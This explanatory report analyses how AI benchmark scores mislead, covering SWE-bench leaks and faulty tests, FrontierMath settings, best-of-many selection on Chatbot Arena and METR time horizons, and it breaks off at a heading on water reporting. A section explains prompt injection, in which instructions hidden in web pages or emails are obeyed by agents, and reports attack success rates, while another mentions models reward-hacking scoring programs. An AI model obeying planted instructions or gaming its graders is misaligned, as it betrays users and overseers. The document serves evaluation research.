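Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by disguising the old tasks. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code around the bug without changing its behavior. They ran the projects' tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. The four models' first-attempt success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, or 30 to 72 tasks. Renaming lowered the rates more than any other single change.

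To check whether the disguised code was simply harder to work with, the team applied the same changes to tasks from March 2026, which people had written after the models came out. Success rates held steady on those tasks, so the drop on Verified probably comes from the models' familiarity with the original code. The models still needed more steps on the disguised versions of the newer tasks, so the disguise did make the work somewhat harder. The experiment cannot distinguish the effect of leaked answers from that of general knowledge of Django, which a human expert would also have. It covered mostly small, cheap models, so the drop for the strongest ones is unknown.

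The last method compares a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. This is impossible within Verified, because every task is older than any recent model's cut-off. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used the method to test how well GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, forecast research topics. The model's top five guesses included a correct topic 74.4 percent of the time for periods its training data might have covered and 72.8 percent for later ones. The 1.6-point difference had a 95 percent interval from −5.3 to +8.5 points, and the two periods also differed in the number of papers and possibly in difficulty, so the result neither shows contamination nor rules it out.

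Brand and Denain mention an older, contrary result from SWE-bench Multimodal, a 2024 variant with screenshots, where the model did better on issues from after its cut-off. They suspected that those issues were easier, and there were few of them. Dates can also mislead because a question may be older than its benchmark. Anand notes that similar versions of several problems from a 2025 mathematics competition were online before the contest.

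Some answers leak through the task itself. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution in the issue or its comments for about a third of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't count this as a flaw, because real bug reports often suggest a fix. This disagreement is about what the benchmark should measure, so better leak detection would not settle it.

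### The case that contamination matters little

Anthropic has the most detailed argument that leaked answers explain little of its models' progress. A Claude-based auditor compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised the gold patch. Anthropic then removed every task on which any attempt by any of its models looked suspicious, and rescored the models. At its reference setting, which removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench, Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Before any tasks were removed, the lead on Verified was 13.1 points (93.9 against 80.8 percent). The lead also persisted at stricter and looser settings, and Anthropic saw similar gains on private tests.

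This is good evidence about the gap between two models but weaker evidence about either score, because two models that have both seen the answers can both score too high without changing the gap. The auditor looks for copied code, so it would miss a model that remembers which file to edit but writes the fix in its own way. Anthropic acknowledges that its model seems to have memorised some of the harder tasks.

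Its second piece of evidence comes from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Most of the questions and answers were in Anthropic's training data. The company wrote altered versions of 100 questions, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered questions than on the originals. Either the leaked answers had not helped much, or the new questions were slightly easier.

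Newer models still recall fixes on other benchmarks. Endor Labs, a software security company, disqualified 38 of Claude Fable 5's 200 results on its secure-coding benchmark, almost all because the model had memorised the original fix. The model's published pass rate therefore depends on a disqualification rule that few other benchmarks apply.

### Passing the tests and acceptable work

Passing the tests is only one definition of "solved". METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review patches for 95 of Verified's tasks. The AI patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, and the reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected about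 half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

Maintainers also reject some good work, or at least work that a project once accepted. When METR showed them the original human fixes, they accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. Test scores were on average 24 points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates, and 35 points higher than the unadjusted ones. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60 percent of tasks and maintainers would accept its work on 25 percent, the adjustment raises the 25 to 37 and reduces the gap from 35 points to 23. The adjustment is reasonable if reviewers are about as likely to be too harsh on an AI's good patches as on a person's.

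METR does not interpret its result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after review.

METR also had maintainers look at failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This count measures something different from OpenAI's finding that 82 of 138 difficult tasks were flawed. OpenAI's reviewers checked whether a task's tests could reject a correct fix, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good enough to accept. A patch that fails an unfair test may have real faults as well. METR's three projects also did not include Django.

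The definition of "solved" can reverse a ranking. Senior SWE-Bench, a newer benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, has a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also requires good code and sensible design. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports both rates.

| Model, July 2026 | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
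| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 is first by ten points on one measure and last on the other. Three weeks later, Snorkel AI (2026) revised the benchmark, and GPT-5.5's tasteful rate almost doubled to 29.5 percent, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. The model was listed under the same name, but its settings may have changed too.

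### SWE-bench Pro and its audits

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's recall probe had found fewer and milder leaks in Pro than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch.

The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was tests too lenient to check the feature in question. One task's tests required a wrong answer because they came from a version of the project that still had the bug.

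| Audit of SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post, February | 100 random tasks | Many tests too lenient |
| Datacurve, May | 30 random tasks, with a model judging each attempt | Tests accepted wrong fixes 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time |
| OpenAI's agents with a researcher, July | 286 suspicious tasks | 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark |
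| OpenAI's hired engineers, July | The same 286 tasks | 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark |

Datacurve's percentages, reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, are shares of attempts, while OpenAI's are shares of tasks, so they are not comparable. The two OpenAI counts are comparable and differ by 49 tasks because the engineers were stricter than the agents. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI settled on "about 30 percent" and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates this to 8 July.

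For Pro, the ceiling calculation must first exclude tasks with lenient tests, which count as "broken" but raise scores. OpenAI's agents judged the tests too lenient in 4.1 percent of tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 percent. Excluding those leaves 170 or 180 broken tasks that could block a correct fix, which puts the ceiling at about 75 to 77 percent. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, so the top model must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers thought could block a correct fix.

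A project's folder can contain a record of its later changes, including the fix, which models can copy. Epoch AI deletes that record before it runs Verified and cuts off internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis found that models were copying solutions from this record in Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents. Changing that one component raised the index score of OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73.

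OpenAI had something to gain from dropping Pro, since its models did badly on it. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. OpenAI also published its audit in the week it released a new model. Datacurve had an interest too, because it makes the replacement. But the LessWrong audit had found the same kinds of fault months earlier.

DeepSWE avoids several of these problems. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted them to the projects concerned, and its hand-written tests check what the software does instead of how the programmer built it. Datacurve audited its own tests and found that they accepted wrong fixes 0.3 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1 percent of the time. The set is small, so each task is worth almost one percentage point.

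## Scores that depend on attempts, tools and selection

Even on a benchmark with sound tests and no leaked answers, a model's score depends on how long the model may work on each question, how many attempts it gets, what tools it can use, and which of several results its developer publishes. These conditions can change the score severalfold.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and said it had solved 25.2 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI built the benchmark from original problems by more than 60 mathematicians, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. After OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI tested it independently and measured a score of about 10 percent, which it published on 18 April 2025 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

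Part of the explanation was public from the start, because Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that the score above 25 percent came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computing for each answer. Gülen (2025) adds that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's 10 percent. The higher score became the headline figure.

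Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, suggested other possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model in a test, such as tools, prompts and retry rules). It might also have tested o3 on a different set of problems, since the benchmark had 180 problems in November 2024 and Epoch AI used a later version with 290. If the larger set contains the smaller one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A quarter of the 180 problems is 45, which is 15.5 percent of 290, so the same model under the same conditions would have scored at least 15.5 percent even if it had failed every added problem.

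The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release o3 on its own puzzle benchmark, said that the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computing than the one it had tested. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, reported that the pre-release o3 scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 limit and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). The extra computing roughly halved the failures. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each factor contributed to the FrontierMath gap, but the 25 percent score came from a configuration that customers could not use.

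Epoch AI's own score also depends on its settings. Under the current rules, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code for at most 30 seconds at a time. It must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the test ends at a million. A model that needs 700,000 tokens to solve a problem therefore fails it, though it might solve it in a test with a higher limit.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has seen most of it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the group needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI withholds some problems or solutions from OpenAI, so it can compare a model's scores on the material OpenAI has with its scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the main set, GPT-5.4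 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the others. On Tier 4, a smaller set of harder problems, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI can see and 55 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

GPT-5.4 Pro has since surpassed both of o3's scores, reaching 50 percent on the main set and 38 percent on Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. The best score had reached 94 percent by September, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

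### The best of 27 versions

A developer can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. The best-known dispute over this practice involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

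*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that a few companies had tested many unreleased models on the site under false names. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

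Each rating combines a model's real strength with luck, because it depends on which visitors happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose that all 27 versions are equally good and that the errors in their ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution. The size of a typical error is the standard error. One rating has a 97.7 percent chance of being less than two standard errors too high. The chance that this holds for all 27 is

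0.977^27 ≈ 0.54

so the best of them has a 46 percent chance of being at least two standard errors too high, compared with 2.3 percent for a single version. The average excess comes from weighting every possible error x by the chance that one version has that error and the other 26 have smaller ones:

expected excess = ∫ x × 27 × φ(x) × Φ(x)^26 dx ≈ 2.0 standard errors

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of x. The result in points depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points. Singh and colleagues' test models had wider margins, which imply a standard error of about 11 points.

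| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 6.3 | In points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 25 |

To test the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

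The operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that the company can look at the scores to choose which model to release. He thought the policy gave companies a strong incentive to game the leaderboard.

A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes the size of the effect. The paper's headline simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but LMArena pointed out that this number depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. (Elsewhere the paper gives about 50 points for 20 versions, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure.) LMArena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It also argued that the margins of error of the two identical models overlap,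 that any developer may test unreleased models, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

LMArena is right about the identical models, because two ratings with those margins will differ by 17 points or more by chance about a quarter of the time. It is also right that selection can find real improvements. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger model is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not luck alone. If versions differ in true strength by about as much as their ratings vary by chance, half of the winner's expected lead is real. But a real gain in visitors' votes may not carry over to other uses, and 11 points can still move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

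LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. It does, but slowly if the site pools old and new votes. A bias of 11 points after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000, and the launch-day headlines would have been published long before then.

The policy LMArena (2025) adopted that May labels a score "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel. A developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label, even though the best score among 10 equally good versions is expected to be 1.5 standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

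### Attack success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Selection and repeated attempts also affect measures of harm, where a high number is bad for the developer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make a model misbehave. Developers often report it for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent will obey it.

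The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for the model charts the attacks' success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the values as 4.7, 33.6 and 63 percent.

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

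1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts | Reported rate | Formula, p = 4.7% | Formula, if only 63% of scenarios can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts and far too high at 100, most likely because the test scenarios differ in difficulty. An average of 4.7 percent can describe a model that is slightly vulnerable everywhere, or one that is quite vulnerable in some situations and safe in others. The last column assumes that 7.5 percent of attempts succeed in 63 percent of scenarios and none succeed in the rest, which reproduces all three rates almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit as well, including some in which the remaining scenarios would fail after thousands of attempts, so the success rate could rise above 63 percent with more attempts. A similar gap would appear if the attempts were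 very similar to one another, because the tenth would add little to the first nine. An attacker who learns from failures would have the opposite effect, making the success rate higher than the formula predicts.

The same pattern appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. In coding tests against the model in its thinking mode, 7.03 percent of single attempts succeeded, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 57.5 percent of scenarios. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be practically 100 percent. In browser tests, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one of 10 attempts succeeded in 62.8 percent of the 129 scenarios, compared with the 98 percent expected if attempts were independent.

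A quoted attack rate should therefore include its unit. VentureBeat's headline used the browser figure of about 31 percent of attempts, before safeguards. Counting scenarios instead of attempts roughly doubles it to 62.8 percent. With the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its own products, the rates fall to 3.9 percent of scenarios and 0.5 percent of attempts. The largest of these four figures is about 125 times the smallest, although all four come from one model in one set of tests.

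The number of attempts can also reverse comparisons. In the coding tests without safeguards, Opus 4.8 looked three times as vulnerable as its predecessor Opus 4.7 after one attempt (7.03 against 2.34 percent), but slightly less vulnerable after 200 (57.5 against 60 percent), a difference of one scenario out of 40. In a set of 14 computer-use scenarios, adding safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate from 7.14 to 5.11 percent but raised the 200-attempt rate from 50 to 57.1 percent, because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

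Comparisons over time also depend on the attacker. In coding, the attack success rate within 200 attempts was 10 percent for Opus 4.5 and 57.5 percent for Opus 4.8, but the later test used a stronger attacker. Gray Swan trained it because its previous automated attacker had stopped finding successful attacks on the newest models, and Anthropic warns readers not to compare the results across cards. The browser tests may instead make Opus 4.8 look safer than it is, because testers developed those attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on Opus 4.8, which may have weaknesses of its own that they did not look for.

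### Who decides that an attack worked

A person, model or program must also judge whether each attempt succeeded. For its browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. Anthropic found that the judge almost never missed a successful attack but sometimes counted a failed one as a success, so the published rate was probably too high. For Opus 4.8, it used a program that checks in the test environment whether the attack succeeded.

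A judge's false alarms matter more as attempts increase. If a judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in a thousand as a success, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points to a per-attempt rate. But if all 100 attempts at a scenario fail, there is a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.999^100) of at least one false alarm, and the scenario then counts as broken. A judge that misses real successes can make a vulnerable model look safe, especially when the developer reports only single attempts.

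The choice of denominator also changes the score. In both sets of browser tests, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. If a model encounters 50 of 100 planted instructions and obeys 10, its attack success rate is 20 percent under that rule, but 10 percent if all the planted instructions count. Anthropic's rule measures resistance better, because otherwise a model could look safer by being bad at navigating websites.

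### Many attempts for ability, few for safety

Allowing more attempts raises both capability scores and attack success rates. A developer therefore benefits from allowing many attempts when it advertises what a model can do and few when it reports how often the model misbehaves.

Capability scores also gain less from repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems in each of two runs, one in OpenAI's web app and one in Epoch AI's usual scaffold. It solved four of the problems in both runs, so it solved 8 at least once, which raises its score from 13 percent to 17 percent. If it had had a 12.5 percent chance of solving each problem in each run, the expected total would have been about 11.

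The realistic number of attempts depends on the use. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when someone can easily recognise the right answer, for example by running a program's tests. A person who can't tell which of ten answers is correct benefits little from the extra attempts. Attackers usually can tell when they have succeeded, and a single instruction planted on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page. At Opus 4.8's safeguarded rate of 0.5 percent of attempts, 10,000 such encounters would produce about 50 successful attacks. Multi-attempt rates are therefore often more relevant to safety than single-attempt rates.

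Anthropic's cards give both kinds of rate, including unflattering ones. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives only one robustness score for prompt injection, 0.963, measured with known attacks on the model's connections to outside services. If that means 3.7 percent of attempts succeed, the formula gives a 31 percent chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and 98 percent after 100. The true rates are probably lower, as they were for Claude, but they can't be calculated from a single score.

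## Time horizons: the success rate behind the hours

Most benchmarks fix a set of tasks and report the share that a model solves. The research group METR instead fixes a success rate and reports the length of the tasks a model completes at that rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. At a 50 percent success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. At 80 percent, the horizons of those best models would be several times shorter.

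### From test results to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest example, picking a shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. A long one, making a trading program run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

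METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. (The geometric mean multiplies the times and takes a root, so one very slow person pulls it up less than an ordinary average.) Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent to near zero as tasks get longer:

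ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the model's 50 percent horizon. The left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The log-odds fall by β each time the logarithm of t rises by one. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50 percent.

A success rate of 80 percent means odds of four to one, so the right side must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives

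80% horizon = h × 4^(−1/β)

If β is 1, a horizon of 27 hours becomes 27 ÷ 4 = 6.75 hours. If β is 0.5, the divisor is 16 and the result is 1.7 hours. (Some analyses use logarithms to base 2, which makes β about 0.69 times as large for the same curve.)

METR's published pairs show which values of β are realistic. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes them for two OpenAI models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied β |
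|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.81 |

GPT-5's time horizon was 49 percent longer than o3's at a 50 percent success rate and 25 percent longer at an 80 percent success rate. For a model with the same β as GPT-5 (the slope of the fitted success curve), a horizon of 27 hours at 50 percent would be about 4.9 hours at 80 percent.

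The 50 percent mark comes from psychological testing, where a question's difficulty is the ability at which someone has an even chance of answering it. METR also publishes the 80 percent figure. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. With β at 1, the formula would convert a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours into a 99 percent horizon of 16 minutes, but a fitted curve is least reliable that far from its middle.

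### "Works for 27 hours"

METR explains in its FAQ that the hours in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work on its own. It adds that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives a model the same kind of job every day may therefore find that it almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

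People also read more into the number as they pass it on. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the November results without mentioning a success rate in its headline. Twenty-seven hours is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and the time horizon at an 80 percent success rate is less than a day. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many posts that share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference because its tasks are self-contained and mostly about software, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

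### Whose time counts

A person who knows a project well works faster than a newcomer, so a task's length in hours depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed both groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR uses people without prior context, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. If the same ratio held for the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's time. The contractor's time is a fair basis for a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer, but the maintainer's is fairer if the company's own engineer would do the job.

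METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

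*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the human completion time for 29 percent of METR's 228 tasks is an expert's estimate, because METR had too few valid human results. The share is much higher for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post, says that people could use AI help on one group of METR's tasks, which would shorten their times and lower the models' horizons.

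Comparing models with people's actual success rates makes the result even more sensitive. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a calculation. The same method gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 35.9 minutes if motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. When two curves fall at nearly the same rate, a small change in either one moves their crossing point a long way. METR's fixed 50 percent threshold avoids this problem, but the resulting horizon can't show whether a model is more reliable than a person.

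### How a new task set changed old scores

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed 53, and doubled the number of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the 50 percent horizons before and after these changes.

| Model | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
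| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR changed its test tasks, GPT-5's time horizon went from 16 times GPT-4's to 59 times, even though the models were the same. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

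The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The figure for the whole period from 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Kwa and colleagues had argued that the slope is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the horizons together. The revision is a partial exception, because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

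*How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models in 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range covered by only 14 tasks in the original set. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for them. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

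### Scoring by program, and scoring cheats

Programs score the tasks behind the horizon, so the tasks are limited to work whose results a program can check. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. For example, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

A scoring program can also pass a model that cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR searches for such "reward hacks" with keywords and language models, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to re-score them. Their decisions can change the horizon substantially. If a model passes half of the 27-hour tasks and reviewers reject a fifth of those passes, its success rate falls to 40 percent, or odds of two to three. If β is 1 and the log-odds drop equally at every length, the horizon falls from 27 hours to 27 × 2/3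 = 18 hours. With β at 0.5, it falls to 12 hours.

### The top of the range

By early 2026 the strongest models could do most of METR's tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate their limits. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. The choice of statistical method also began to matter more. METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. In May METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

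The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers and comes from a new set with longer tasks, used for METR's November update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 2025 paper's seven-month doubling time. This does not necessarily mean that progress has sped up since January, because the new doubling time of about 110 days lies between the two that METR gave in January for models since 2023 and since 2024.

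The update's full title includes the statement that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing enough people on tasks that take several days is slow and expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The work that matters most for automating AI research also tends to lack a checkable answer, so METR had its own staff grade some tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar", where models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few such tasks to fit a curve, so these results can't be converted to hours. METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal, called such tasks "much harder to study,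 and especially to quantify".

### Horizons on real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published for tasks inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, Naam's estimates based on the chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, so the chart-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam made these estimates by converting the models' scores on an Epoch AI index into METR's units, so they are not METR's own measurements.

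The gap looks smaller at a 50 percent success rate. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is 7 to 14 times as long, though the models may differ. Part of the gap at 80 percent may come from tasks that nobody could complete as assigned, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 percent of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

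METR would expect some gap. It has said that horizons across all economically valuable work probably range over several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, but that performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, which would keep the gap about constant. Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October 2026. If that continues, even a correct doubling time from METR's tasks would overstate how fast AI is improving at ordinary work. But the evidence for a widening gap so far covers only a few months at one company.

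## Standards for reporting energy and water

Google's figure of 0.26 ml of water for a Gemini prompt and Mistral's 45 ml for a page of text differ partly because each company chose its own counting rules. An international standard defines water usage effectiveness (WUE), an EU regulation requires data centres to report it, and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol covers the carbon from purchased electricity. All three still let reporters make choices that can change a figure severalfold.

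### What the WUE standard measures

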